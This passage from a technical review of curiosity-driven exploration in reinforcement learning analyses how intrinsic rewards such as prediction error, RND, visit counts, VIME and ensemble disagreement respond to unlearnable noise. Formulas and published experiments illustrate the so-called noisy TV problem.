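KL-KSA is also approximated, because computing the entropy of the factorised model's beliefs about all tiles together would take too long. Aslanides instead scales the tiles' estimated payout probabilities so that they add up to 1 and uses the entropy of the result, which is not the quantity in the theorems about KL-KSA. The scaling treats the tiles as competing locations for a single dispenser, which suits this maze. With two dispensers that had equal payout probabilities, the entropy would still be 1 bit after the agent had learned everything. But changes in the entropy would fade as the estimates settled, so the agent would not get stuck on the random payouts.

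To save more time, the planner sets the utility of each simulated step to minus the entropy of the agent's beliefs after that step, instead of the drop in entropy during it. Aslanides argues that this doesn't affect the agent's choices, because the entropy at the start is the same for all plans. That is right for a single step, but over six steps the sum of these utilities counts a gain on the first step six times and a gain on the last step once. This makes the agent prefer more strongly to get information early, but it still gains nothing from known noise.

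The plans are also short and incomplete. Five actions over six steps give 15,625 sequences, and 600 simulations can try less than 4% of them. Many simulations waste steps moving back and forth, because the planner doesn't detect that left followed by right returns the agent to the same tile. If everything new is more than six steps away, KL-KSA may wander at random even though it has more to learn.

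The dispenser is the only source of both noise and reward, so an agent that gets stuck on it also collects a lot of reward. With the dispenser-location model, Shannon-KSA and Square-KSA earned more reward than AIξ, an agent with the same prior and planner that directly seeks reward. Aslanides had expected AIξ's reward to be an upper limit, and the result remains unexplained. Giving AIξ's planner 2,000 simulations per step led to a similar result, and Aslanides thought a bug was implausible.

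However, the upper limit applies only to the average over all possible dispenser locations, and only if the agent plans perfectly. Every run used the same maze with the dispenser in one corner, where an agent that searches in a different order could do better. This may not explain the whole difference, but it means the result contradicts no theorem. The results could also depend heavily on this particular maze.

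### Many environments and six rewards

In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) used a program to generate random environments instead of relying on a single maze. Their main experiments use environments with 100 states, divided into four rooms of 16 states each and corridors containing the other 36. The rooms come in four types. A "sink" room has 50 extra one-way connections leading in from elsewhere, and a "source" room has 50 leading out to elsewhere. In a "stochastic" room, an action takes the agent to a random neighbour of its current state. A "neutral" room has none of these features. The five classes of environment are one with only neutral rooms, one for each special type of room, and a mixed class with one room of every type.

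The agents can see which state they are in, and they estimate the transition probabilities by counting. Their prior counts as one observation, spread evenly over the 100 states. Each agent seeks one of six intrinsic rewards:

- Surprise is −log of the probability that the agent gave to the transition that occurred, which is essentially Shannon-KSA's utility.
- Information gain is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the agent's predictions before and after the update.
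- Novelty is higher for states that the agent has visited less often.
- Empowerment is higher for states where the agent's actions give it more control over what happens next.
- The maximum occupancy principle adds to surprise a reward for varied actions.
- Successor-predecessor exploration favours states that are hard to reach from most other places.

None of these is a squared measure. A seventh agent acts at random for comparison. The same group's *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* uses matching definitions of novelty, surprise and information gain to model people's choices.

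Like the rewards that Storck and colleagues tried, this information gain concerns predictions of the next state, not beliefs about hypotheses. It fades faster on noise than KL-KSA's utility does. After n tosses of a coin of unknown bias, it falls roughly as 1/n², while KL-KSA's utility falls roughly as 1/n.

Gruaz and colleagues scored the agents on the share of states not yet visited, the error in the estimated transition probabilities, and how unevenly the agent spread its visits over the states. They ran each agent for 2,000 steps in 50 environments of each class. The agents planned much further ahead than those of Aslanides, since a reward 50 steps away still counted half as much as an immediate one. They also tuned the randomness of the agents' choices separately for each of the 90 combinations of reward, score and class, using the first 500 steps, which gave each reward a good chance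 of performing well early on.

### What happened in the stochastic rooms

Agents that sought surprise and agents that sought information gain were generally good at finding new states and learning the transition probabilities. In the stochastic environments, however, the surprise-seeking agents, unlike those seeking information gain, tended to stay in the random room once they had learned enough about their surroundings, so they visited the states unevenly. Agents following the maximum occupancy principle did the same.

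The size of the rewards explains why the surprise-seeking agent explores first and then gets stuck. Any result of an untried action has a probability of 1/100 under the prior, so it yields ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats of surprise. A familiar random action with four equally likely results yields only about 1.4 nats, so untried actions are more attractive at first. But the surprise from a familiar predictable action falls towards zero, while the random action keeps yielding about 1.4 nats. By contrast, the information gain from the random action is only about 0.00014 nats after 100 uses.

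In Aslanides's noise trap, the entropy-seeking agents got more reward from the noise than from any discovery, so they never began to explore. The stochastic room attracts agents less strongly, and an agent can learn most of its environment before getting stuck there. In a short experiment with weak noise, agents that seek surprise could therefore seem no more prone to getting stuck than agents that seek information gain.

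Gruaz and colleagues found more evidence for this by calculating all the rewards along the path of a randomly acting agent in the mixed environments. While the agent was still learning, surprise and information gain had a correlation of at least 0.87, because both are high for unfamiliar actions and low for familiar, predictable ones. Once the agent knew all the transition probabilities, information gain was always zero, so its correlation with surprise was undefined.

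In runs of 10,000 steps in the mixed environments, the surprise-seeking agents eventually spent a large fraction of their time in the stochastic room. The agents that sought information gain explored effectively, but as their reward approached zero, their behaviour became increasingly random, like KL-KSA's in the maze. This is a drawback here because an agent that moves at random spends most of its time in the sink room, which is easy to enter and hard to leave.

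*From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) groups information gain with novelty among the drives that often make agents get stuck at the noisy TV. Neither drive trapped agents in these simulations. Novelty-driven agents may have moved on because the stochastic room has only 16 states, which soon become familiar. A screen that showed a new state in every frame would be a harder test. Agents driven by information gain didn't get stuck because their counts were accurate, which let their predictions settle even where the outcomes stayed random.

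### Combining information gain with novelty

To check whether the rankings depended on the five classes, Gruaz and colleagues created 135 variants by changing the number and size of the rooms and how much the mazes branched. On average, information gain was the best reward for discovering states and learning the transition probabilities, and novelty was best for spreading visits evenly. One exception was environments with many connections into a sink, where agents that sought information gain tried every connection and kept falling in, while novelty-seeking agents explored more efficiently.

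An agent that gave equal weight to novelty and information gain came close to the best score on all three measures in every class. Novelty gives the agent a reason to keep moving after it has learned the transition probabilities, which makes up for the main weakness of information gain.

The choice of measure also affected how quickly agents found external rewards. Information gain did best when the reward was present from the start, or when it appeared after 2,000 steps and the agent was told where. Novelty did best when the reward appeared unannounced after 2,000 steps, because the agent was still visiting every part of its world. A combination of the two, with three quarters of the weight on information gain, was close to the best in all three cases.

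## Deep learning experiments: rewards for prediction error and novelty

The agents in the previous section counted outcomes or kept a weight for every hypothesis, which is possible only in small worlds. An agent that plays a video game from the screen rarely sees the same image twice. Deep reinforcement learning handles such input with neural networks, programs with many numbers that training adjusts step by step to reduce an error. An ordinary network makes a single prediction and keeps no weighted hypotheses, so designers can't directly compute KL-KSA's information gain from it. Many have therefore returned to Schmidhuber's first idea and used the network's prediction error as the intrinsic reward.

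### The error that remains after training

Suppose the next percept is a number x. Given what the agent has seen and done, x has mean m and variance σ², and the network predicts f. The error x − f is the sum of (x − m) and (m − f). Squaring it produces a cross term, 2(x − m)(m − f), which averages to zero because x − m does. This leaves

expected squared error = (m − f)² + σ².

The first term is the model's own error, which training can bring towards zero. The second, σ², is the variance of the noise, which no choice of f can reduce. In a deterministic part of the world σ² is zero, so the reward approaches zero as the network learns. When the agent watches static, the reward falls towards σ² and stays there. For an image, each term is a sum over the pixels.

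The same happens with log loss, another name for the log score. If μ(e) is the true probability of percept e and q(e) is the model's, then

−Σ μ(e) log q(e) = Ent(μ) + KL(μ‖q).

Training can bring the divergence to zero, but the entropy remains. So an agent with this reward and a perfect model values noise exactly as Shannon-KSA does.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) define curiosity as log loss and assume that predictions follow a normal distribution with a fixed variance, which turns log loss into squared error apart from constants. They conclude that even with a perfect model the agent will seek the transitions with the highest entropy. This is only roughly right for squared error, because a perfect model's expected squared error is the variance of the outcome. Suppose one pixel is randomly 0 or 1, and another randomly takes one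 of 256 evenly spaced shades from 0 to 1. The first has 1 bit of entropy and the second has 8, so Shannon-KSA prefers the second. But the variance is 0.25 for the first pixel and only 0.084 for the second, so an agent that seeks squared error prefers the first.

Burda and colleagues add that this can happen even when the world isn't random. A poor learning algorithm, too simple a model or hidden information can also leave a prediction error that never goes away.

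### Predicting only what the agent can influence

One response is to leave the reward as it is and remove the noise from what the network has to predict. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. An agent that predicts pixels stays curious about the leaves forever because it can't predict where each one will be. The paper divides the causes of change in an image into things the agent controls, things it doesn't control but that can affect it (such as a car driven by someone else), and things it doesn't control that can't affect it (such as the leaves). A good reward should depend only on the first two.

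Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) is meant to learn this distinction. An encoder network turns each image into 288 numbers, called features. An inverse model predicts which action the agent took between two successive images from their features, and the encoder and inverse model are trained together to improve this prediction. A separate forward model predicts the next features from the current features and the action. The agent's intrinsic reward is proportional to the forward model's squared error.

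The reward still has a noise floor, but it is the variance of the features instead of the pixels. Moving leaves don't help the inverse model guess the agent's action, so training doesn't favour features that represent them. If the features don't depend on the leaves, the leaves add nothing to the reward.

*Sensorimotor World Models* (2026), which reuses the idea for a different purpose, points out that only the inverse model's error trains ICM's encoder. If the forward model's error also trained it, the encoder could make prediction trivially easy by giving every image the same features. But because it doesn't, nothing in ICM's training directly penalises noise that remains in the features.

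The inverse model also doesn't quite make the distinction that Pathak and colleagues wanted. Another driver's car can hit the agent, but its movements may carry no information about the agent's last action, so the features may omit it. Burda and colleagues list this as a possible drawback of these features.

Pathak and colleagues tested ICM in a maze of nine rooms based on the video game Doom. In addition to its intrinsic reward, the agent received a reward of 1 for finding a vest about 270 steps from its starting point. When they replaced 40% of every image with white noise, ICM still achieved a perfect score. A version that predicted pixels had solved the maze without noise but did much worse with it.

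This shows that ICM can ignore a large amount of noise, but not that it resists being drawn to noise. The white noise covered the same part of the image wherever the agent went, so it gave even the pixel-predicting agent no reason to prefer one place over another. The noise may have harmed that agent in other ways. It added roughly the same reward at every step, and finding the vest ended the episode, so the agent could collect more reward by not finding it. Random variation in this extra reward would also have made unfamiliar rooms harder to identify.

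### Giving the agent a remote control

ICM protects against noise only if the noise is unrelated to the agent's actions. Suppose the agent has a remote control, and pressing the button switches a television to a random channel. The inverse model can then use a change in the picture to infer that the agent pressed the button. The encoder processes each image separately, so the inverse model can detect the change only if the encoder gives different channels different features. The forward model can't predict the features of the next channel, so each press yields reward.

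Burda and colleagues built this experiment in 2018. They had trained agents with no reward except prediction error in 54 environments, mostly Atari games, and had not seen the problem in the games. They therefore used a 3D maze with nine rooms, where the agent started in the room farthest from the goal. It could move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing, and it received a reward of 1 at the goal. The agent never found the goal without intrinsic reward, but it usually learned to reach it every time when it also received an intrinsic reward for prediction error.

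They then added a television and an action that changed the channel. Learning became drastically slower, both with ICM's features and with the features of a random, untrained network. Some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently when training ran long enough. The experiment measured the delay in learning the task but not how long the agents watched television. The reward at the goal also gave the agents a reason to leave the television, which agents with only intrinsic reward would not have had.

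*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) describes similar behaviour in another 3D simulator, where curious agents kept firing a weapon because this changed what they saw. It proposes counting an observation as novel only if the agent would need many steps to reach it from the observations in its memory. The view after a shot is one step away from the view before it, so it doesn't count as novel, and by the same logic a new television channel wouldn't either.

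In these cases the agent produces its own unpredictable percepts, which is the gap in Orseau's argument that knowledge cannot be faked.

### A prediction target without noise

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) attributes prediction error to four causes: too little data, randomness in what the network has to predict, a model that is too limited or lacks information, and training that fails to find the best predictions. Only the first is a useful guide to exploration. The paper's method, Random Network Distillation (RND), removes the second and third by changing what the network has to predict.

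RND uses two networks. The target network has fixed random weights and turns each observation into a list of numbers. The predictor network learns to produce the same numbers from the same observation, and the intrinsic reward is the squared difference between the two outputs. The agent no longer has to predict what will happen next. Because the target is a fixed function of the predictor's input, the noise term σ² is zero. The predictor could in principle match the target perfectly, and its error should be high mainly on observations unlike those it has trained on.

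Burda and colleagues tested the effect of this change on Atari games. They built a second agent that predicted the random features of the next observation from the current observation and action, and kept the rest of the method the same. The games sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, a setting called "sticky actions".

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms and few rewards, the second agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. At the boundary, it could not predict whether one more step would take it across. The uncertainty was at most 1 bit, but the two rooms look different, so a wrong prediction produced a large squared error. The agent's final average score was 400, lower than the 2,497 scored by an agent with no intrinsic reward and the 8,152 scored by the RND agent. Images of both rooms soon become familiar to the RND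 agent, however unpredictable the crossing is.

Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in *Private Eye*, where the scores were 33 and 8,666, and in *Pitfall!*, where neither agent scored any points. In *Venture* and *Gravitar*, the two methods performed about equally well. The problem therefore depends on whether a game contains a place where small random events have large visible effects. These results are better evidence that the noisy TV problem matters in practice than results from a purpose-built trap would be, because the games' designers did not set out to distract curious agents.

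### Random images that are always new

Random network distillation (RND) has no irreducible error from noise, but a screen of static can still yield reward because each frame is an image the predictor has never seen. A frame produces an error if the predictor doesn't generalise well enough from earlier frames.

At one extreme, suppose the screen has 42 × 42 pixels and the target network just multiplies each pixel by a fixed random weight and adds up the results. A predictor of the same form could work out all 1,764 weights from 1,764 independent frames, and every new frame after that would yield zero reward. At the other extreme, a predictor that merely memorised the answer for each image would learn nothing from earlier frames about the next one, so the static would yield reward for as long as the images kept changing.

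Real networks lie somewhere in between. Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new images of the other digit fell as the number of training examples increased. So the predictor generalised within a class of images, but it did not learn the target well enough to make its error equally low on unfamiliar digits.

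That balance is hard to control. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists two serious drawbacks of RND, one of which is that the reward gradually disappears as the network generalises. The same effect would help an agent facing static. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) notes that how fast the reward falls with repeated visits isn't well defined, because it depends on how the network happens to learn. RND therefore has no counterpart to the formulas for an ideal Bayesian agent.

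RND also divides the reward by a running estimate of how much the total intrinsic reward varies. This keeps the reward on a similar scale throughout training, but a small reward left over from noise can therefore still influence the agent after other sources of novelty have faded.

Even without static, the reward can persist in situations the agent rarely experiences. The RND agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull after it had collected all the game rewards it could reliably get. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous situations remain novel because the agent seldom manages to reach them.

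### Counting visits

A simpler way to reward novelty is to count the agent's visits to each state and give a bonus of 1/n or 1/√n on the nth visit. Counting involves no prediction, so it has no noise floor either. It works well if the noise has only a few possible outcomes, as in the random room of Gruaz and colleagues.

A bonus based on visit counts shrinks more slowly when there are more possible images. With a bonus of 1/√n, an agent has to see a state 100 times before the bonus falls to 0.1. If all outcomes are equally likely, this takes about 200 looks at a coin, 25,600 looks at a pixel with 256 shades, and 6.6 million looks at two such pixels. A whole screen of static practically never repeats an image, so every frame earns the full bonus for a first visit. Pathak and colleagues point out that counting therefore keeps rewarding the agent for watching noise, as errors in predicting pixels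 do.

They extend this criticism to versions of counting for large state spaces, but whether it holds there depends on the details of the method. One version, the pseudo-count, uses a model that estimates how probable each image is, and derives a count from how much that estimate changes when the agent sees the image once more. If the model has learned that the pixels are independent and random, another frame of static barely changes the estimate, so the pseudo-count is high and the bonus low, even though the exact image is new. A model that treated every frame as a separate possibility would not protect the agent from static in this way. The assumption that pixels are independent also determined how soon an ideal agent left the screen.

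### One random coordinate in a four-room maze

Two more recent papers tested whether contrastive learning avoids the problem. This method trains a network to tell pairs that belong together from pairs that don't. Here, each pair consists of a situation and a state, which belong together if the state followed the situation in the agent's experience.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that receives a description of one goal state and no reward. The agent heads for states whose learned features resemble the goal's. At first, nearly all states have such features. As the agent visits states without finding the goal, training makes their features less similar to the goal's, so the agent moves on to other states.

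They compared it with an RND agent in an 11 × 11 maze with four rooms. The RND agent also received a reward for reaching the goal, weighted twice as heavily as its intrinsic reward. Both agents started in the top left corner, and the goal was in the bottom right. The percept included an extra coordinate that took a new random value between 0 and 11 at every step in the bottom left room and was zero everywhere else.

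Without the noise, the goal-conditioned agent succeeded in 98% of attempts and the RND agent in 90%. The noise reduced these rates by similar amounts, about 8% and 11%. The agents differed much more in how long they spent in the noisy room. The RND agent stayed there about two to four times as long as the goal-conditioned agent, even after it had found the goal.

Bastankhah and colleagues also divided the space into cells and measured the share each agent had visited after 300,000 steps. Without noise, the goal-conditioned agent visited 90% of the 121 cells and the RND agent 82%. Adding the random coordinate increased the number of cells to 371, of which the goal-conditioned agent visited 36% and the RND agent 91%. High coverage is a bad sign here because most of the cells differ only in the value of the noise. These counts imply that the noisy room accounts for 275 of the 371 cells, so the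 RND agent must have visited at least 240 of the room's cells.

These results fit the idea that RND rewards new combinations of position and noise. But the times come from two different agents in the same noisy maze, not from one agent with and without noise. The RND agent may have spent longer in that room partly because it tended to spend longer in every room away from the goal. The goal-conditioned agent also had information about its goal, which a purely curious agent lacks.

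A second experiment suggests that a large space of irrelevant states attracts RND even when those states are predictable. The agent now fully controlled the extra coordinate throughout the maze, but changing it did not help the agent reach the goal. Of the resulting 1,331 cells, the RND agent visited 65% and the goal-conditioned agent 40%. We would expect this from a novelty reward, and a curious agent with no task would be right to explore such a space.

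### Random colours on a large grid

In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) use contrastive learning for an agent without a goal. Their method, C-TeC, rewards the agent when the features of its present state and action are far from those of a state it later reaches. The agent therefore seeks situations whose future is hard to predict, which suggests that it might be drawn to unlearnable noise such as television static.

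The formula shows why it need not be. If the network learns perfectly, the expected reward is

entropy of the future state, given the present + average log p(future state),

where p is the future state's overall frequency in the agent's stored experience. Suppose that a region of the world shows one of 256 colours at random. The colour adds 8 bits to the entropy of the future state. But it also makes each particular combination of place and colour 256 times rarer, which subtracts 8 bits from the second term. The two effects cancel. Like KL-KSA's utility, this reward subtracts the noise, though it doesn't measure a change in beliefs.

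The cancellation works for noise with no lasting effect, such as a colour that changes again at the next step, but random movement can still earn the maximum reward. The formula equals minus a Kullback-Leibler divergence, so the reward can't exceed zero, and it reaches zero when the present doesn't help predict the future. This would happen on a tile that sent the agent to random places in the same proportions as they appear in the agent's stored experience. Unpredictable movement doesn't always attract the agent, however. In a small example by Mohamed and colleagues, the agent chose a path with predictable steps over one where it randomly stayed in place 90% of the time.

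For their noisy TV test, Mohamed and colleagues used a grid of 256 × 256 cells with a region of randomly changing colours. The agent visited every cell, and they saw no sign that the noise made exploration worse. This agrees with the formula, but the test is fairly easy to pass, because an agent could spend a long time among the colours and still eventually cover the whole grid. C-TeC was also the only method in this test, so the result doesn't show whether the region would have trapped an agent using ICM or RND.

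Mohamed and colleagues compared the methods on simulated robots without a noisy TV, and C-TeC generally covered more states. They suggest this may be because the rewards of RND and ICM tend to zero once an agent has seen everything, whereas C-TeC's does not. ICM's reward tends to zero only if the features are predictable. With a remote-controlled television, it would stay at the level of the prediction error that learning cannot remove.

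### How strong the noise was and who controlled it

The noise in these experiments differed so much that the results are hard to rank.

| Test | Source of noise | What the agent controlled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathak and colleagues, Doom maze | White noise over 40% of every image | Nothing | ICM succeeded; the pixel-predicting agent struggled |
| Burda and colleagues, 3D maze | Television with random channels | When the channel changed | Much slower learning |
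| Burda and colleagues, *Montezuma's Revenge* | Randomly repeated actions | Whether to stay near a room boundary | Prediction-error agent moved back and forth; RND did not |
| Bastankhah and colleagues, four rooms | One random coordinate in one room | Whether to enter the room | RND agent stayed 2 to 4 times as long as the goal-conditioned agent |
| Mohamed and colleagues, large grid | Random colours in one region | Whether to enter the region | C-TeC covered the whole grid |

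For rewards based on squared error, the harm from noise depends mainly on how much the random event changes the features that the network predicts. The amount of entropy is a poor guide. White noise over 40% of an image contains far more entropy than a repeated action, yet it did not distract the ICM agent, while one uncertain step at a room boundary was enough to ruin an agent's score.

Whether the agent controls the noise matters most for ICM. Its inverse model should ignore the random coordinate and the random colours, even though the agent can approach both, because neither reveals which action the agent took. The television is harder to ignore because the agent's action changes the picture. RND's reward depends on whether the images remain unfamiliar, regardless of what changes them. The random coordinate tested this only mildly, because a network can fairly easily learn a function of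 position and one extra number. A full screen of fresh static would be much harder to learn, and none of these five tests exposed an RND agent to one.

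## Deep learning experiments: approximations of information gain

KL-KSA's information gain requires a set of weighted hypotheses, which an ordinary neural network lacks. Researchers mainly approximate such a set by replacing each network weight with a probability distribution or by training several networks side by side. Either method lets a program estimate information gain from images or robot sensor data. How close the estimate gets to zero on noise depends on training details that the theory leaves out.

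### A belief over network weights

Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016) took the first route in *VIME* (Variational Information Maximizing Exploration), which uses a network to predict the next percept. Each weight has a normal distribution with its own mean and variance, and a small variance means the agent is confident about that weight. After each step, VIME computes how the latest observation would change these distributions. The intrinsic reward is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the updated distributions from the old ones. With exact Bayesian updating, this would be the realised information gain about the weights.

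Exact updating would require an average over all possible settings of the weights, which no computer can calculate for a large network. VIME therefore looks for normal distributions that explain the new observation while staying close to the old belief, and takes a single small step towards them. The part of the reward that comes from changes in the means is then approximately

½ λ² Σ vᵢ gᵢ²,

summed over the weights. Here vᵢ is the variance of the belief about weight i, and λ is the size of the step, which was 0.01 in the experiments. The gradient gᵢ is the rate at which the log loss on the latest observation changes as the mean of weight i changes. Changes in the variances add a second sum of the same form.

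### Squared gradients on pure noise

Houthooft and colleagues do not work out what this formula gives on noise, but a network with a single weight is simple enough to solve. Suppose the weight is the prediction, and the percept x is a random number with mean m and variance R. The belief about the weight has mean μ and variance v. The gradient is then (μ − x)/R.

Once the network has learned the mean (μ = m), the gradient averages to zero because percepts above the mean cancel those below it. But the reward depends on the square of the gradient, which averages R/R² = 1/R. The average reward is therefore ½ λ² v/R, even though the prediction cannot improve.

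So the static yields the same average reward forever unless v shrinks, meaning that the agent becomes more confident as data accumulate. With exact updating from a vague prior, v is R/n after n percepts, and the average reward is λ²/(2n). This is λ² times the 1/(2n) nats that an ideal agent expects to gain from the next toss of a coin.

VIME trains only on the most recent transitions (100,000 in most of the tasks), which limits how far the belief can narrow. In the one-weight example, v cannot fall much below R/100,000, so a tiny reward remains permanently.

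A bigger concern is that VIME divides each reward by the average of the median divergences from several recent trajectories. If the agent has spent those trajectories in front of static, the reward and the divisor shrink together, so the scaled reward does not shrink. In the one-weight example with normally distributed noise, the scaled reward averages about 2.2 whether the agent has seen a thousand percepts or a million, because the mean of a squared normal variable is about 2.2 times its median.

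Houthooft and colleagues defend the scaling by arguing that the variance of the divergences tends to zero once the model has learned everything. This doesn't help with noise, because the median also tends to zero and the ratio of divergence to median keeps varying from one percept to the next. At any given moment, the scaling divides all divergences by the same number, so it preserves which of two observations yields more reward. But it also keeps the curiosity reward large relative to the external reward, so an agent with little left to learn could still neglect its task for the noise.

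None of VIME's experiments included a source of unlearnable noise. In three simulated control tasks with rare rewards, such as getting a car out of a valley, VIME reached the goal in most cases. Random exploration almost never did, and agents rewarded for squared prediction error also did poorly. Houthooft and colleagues also found that adding random noise to an agent's rewards didn't improve its performance, so VIME's advantage doesn't come from randomness in the reward. This experiment didn't test whether noisy percepts attract the agent.

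They did check that the reward fades on learnable data. When they gave a trained network data from outside its training range, the divergence rose sharply, then fell as the network learned to fit the new data.

### Several networks in place of a belief

The second approach trains an ensemble of networks and rewards the agent where their predictions disagree. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, used five networks that each predict the features of the next percept. The networks start from different random weights, and each trains on its own random sample of the agent's experience, drawn with replacement (bootstrapping). Their predictions differ in unfamiliar situations and should converge as data accumulate. The intrinsic reward is the variance of the five predictions.

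This reward doesn't depend on the next percept, so the agent can calculate it before acting. A random percept therefore can't produce reward just by being unexpected, as it can with prediction error and VIME. Noise can affect the reward only through the networks' training.

Measuring disagreement between the networks' errors would not work as well. If the true value is 1 and two networks predict 0 and 2, their errors are equal in size even though their predictions are far apart. Pathak and colleagues tried a reward based on the variance of the errors, and it did significantly worse in Atari games.

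*Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2018) stayed closer to the theory. Its method, MAX, uses an ensemble of networks that each predict a full probability distribution. MAX rewards the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. This is KL-KSA's expected information gain with the networks as equally weighted hypotheses, and the average entropy term explicitly subtracts the noise.

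For continuous percepts, MAX uses quadratic Rényi entropy instead of Shannon entropy, because Shannon entropy has no exact formula for a mixture of normal distributions and quadratic Rényi entropy does. Shyam and colleagues also worried that in a deterministic world the agent would waste effort on making the networks' tiny predicted variances match, so they replaced each variance with a blend of 10% of the prediction and 90% of a fixed upper bound. As a result, the reward depends mainly on differences between the predicted means.

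*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) introduces Plan2Explore, an agent designed to learn from camera images. Its five networks predict 1,024 features of the next image, and they all assume the same fixed variance instead of predicting one. The average entropy of their predictions is therefore the same for every action, so maximising information gain means maximising the entropy of the mixture. This entropy is highest when the means are far apart, so Plan2Explore uses the variance of the means as a substitute for it. Sekar and colleagues note that if the noise differs from place to place, the method measures only what the agent could learn about the mean.

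An ensemble whose networks can only predict normal distributions doesn't necessarily seek noise. Suppose the next percept is one of two very different images. Each network will put the mean of its distribution between the two and, if it can, give it a large variance, as Belikov illustrates. The networks can still agree on this prediction even though it describes the percept poorly.

### How fast disagreement falls on noise

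Pathak and colleagues argue that the disagreement disappears on noise because every network eventually learns to predict the mean. They don't calculate how long this takes, but a simple case gives a rough answer. Suppose the percept is a random number with variance σ², and each network predicts the average of n independent percepts. This average has variance σ²/n, which is also the expected disagreement.

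Bootstrapping gives nearly the same result, an expected disagreement of σ²(n − 1)/n², although all the networks then sample from the same n percepts. Without bootstrapping, fully trained networks of this simple kind would all predict the same average, so their disagreement would be zero however few percepts they were trained on.

The disagreement σ²/n falls at the ideal agent's rate of 1/n, but an information gain should not include the factor σ². With the correct variance in the networks' predictions, a small disagreement of σ²/n corresponds to a gain of about (σ²/n)/(2σ²) = 1/(2n) nats, whatever the contrast of the screen. With a variance of 1 everywhere, as in Plan2Explore's basic formula, the estimate becomes σ²/(2n), so high-contrast noise holds the agent for longer.

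The disagreement falls to 0.01 after 25 observations of a pixel that is randomly 0 or 1, but only after 1.6 million observations of one that is randomly 0 or 255. KL-KSA would value both equally.

Networks also have to learn which inputs are irrelevant. Suppose each network predicts a pixel from all 1,764 pixels of the previous frame, using one weight per pixel. On static, every weight should be zero. For linear models with p weights trained on n frames, the disagreement on familiar kinds of input is roughly pσ²/n. After 10,000 frames it is still about 0.18σ², compared with 0.0001σ² for networks that predict a single average. These networks resemble the ideal agent that needs 71 days to leave a screen because it learns about each pixel separately.

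### Why the disagreement may never reach zero

The σ²/n result assumes that networks give equal weight to everything they have seen. In practice, many networks train with a constant learning rate, which gives recent data more weight. Suppose a network moves its prediction f by a fixed fraction α of each error, so that f becomes f + α(x − f). If V is the variance of f around the true mean, each update multiplies V by (1 − α)² and adds α²σ² of new noise. These effects balance when

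V = ασ²/(2 − α).

With α = 0.01, V settles at about 0.005σ², as if the network had seen only 199 percepts. If the networks process percepts in independent random orders, their disagreement stays at this level (about 82 for the pixel that is 0 or 255) however long the agent watches. Gradually reducing α to zero would remove this lasting disagreement. Giving all networks the same percepts in the same order would also remove it, but they would then agree even in places where the agent still has much to learn.

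Limited memory has a similar effect. If the networks draw their training data from only the latest B percepts, the disagreement can't fall below about σ²/B.

These floors are much lower than σ², the reward that remains for an agent seeking squared prediction error. With α = 0.01, the reward from static is about 200 times smaller. Nearly any real discovery would outweigh it, but an agent that has learned everything else could still end up watching the static. Practical training uses batches of data and adaptive step sizes, so the formulas are only a rough guide.

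### Noise tests of ensemble disagreement

Pathak and colleagues ran three tests with noise. The simplest used images of handwritten digits. Each trial began with a 0 or a 1. A 0 always led to another image of a 0, while a 1 led to a random image of any digit from 2 to 9. After enough training, a good measure should reward both equally, because the agent has nothing more to learn from either. The networks' disagreement fell almost to zero for both, whereas prediction error remained higher for the 1s. This confirms that the networks' predictions converge even on noise, but it doesn't test behaviour, because the agent couldn't choose which digit it saw.

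The second test used the 3D maze with the remote-controlled television, which had drastically slowed agents that sought prediction error. Agents that sought disagreement did about as well as those agents without the television and better with it. This is a fair test of whether an agent can resist noise it controls, but as in the original experiment, the measure was success at reaching the goal, not time spent watching the television.

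The third test used Atari games with sticky actions, where the game repeated the agent's previous action half the time. Disagreement outperformed the earlier methods. In *Pong* it started slightly more slowly than prediction error on random features but eventually scored higher. Pathak and colleagues also tried replacing the ensemble with dropout, which takes less compute and produces varied predictions by randomly switching off parts of a single network, but it did not do as well. So protection from noise depends on how the variation between predictions arises, not only on rewarding it.

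Shyam and colleagues tested MAX in a chain of 50 states, where the effects of moving left and right were swapped in about half the states. MAX explored every transition in about 15 episodes, while two methods that add exploration to ordinary reward seeking had explored only 40% after 60 episodes. They then turned the leftmost state, next to where the agent started, into a "stochastic trap". MAX became slower but still explored the chain in the median of five runs. An ideal agent would also slow down, because a random state has more unknown probabilities to learn than a deterministic one.

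MAX also controlled a simulated four-legged robot exploring a maze, while random noise disturbed the robot's state. MAX reached the far end in 40 episodes, and agents that didn't plan ahead had got about halfway by then. One of those agents used nearly the same measure as MAX but learned only from rewards it had already received, so much of MAX's advantage came from planning towards disagreement. As in the Doom maze, the noise was the same everywhere, so the experiment did not test whether noise attracts the agent.

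The main experiments with Plan2Explore had no added noise, so the claim that it ignores noise rests on the argument that networks converge and on the earlier tests. In these experiments, which covered 20 control tasks, the agent first explored without reward and then had to solve a task using what it had learned. Plan2Explore generally did better than agents that sought prediction error or used a version of MAX, and it almost matched an agent that had received the task's reward throughout. This shows that disagreement is useful for guiding exploration from images.

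### Surprise about a latent state

Another possible reward comes from Plan2Explore's world model, which summarises what the agent has seen in a latent state, a list of numbers much shorter than an image. Before each image arrives, the model predicts a distribution over the next latent state, the latent prior. After the image arrives, it calculates a second distribution, the latent posterior. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between them looks like KL-KSA's information gain, and a designer could use it directly as a reward, although Plan2Explore does not.

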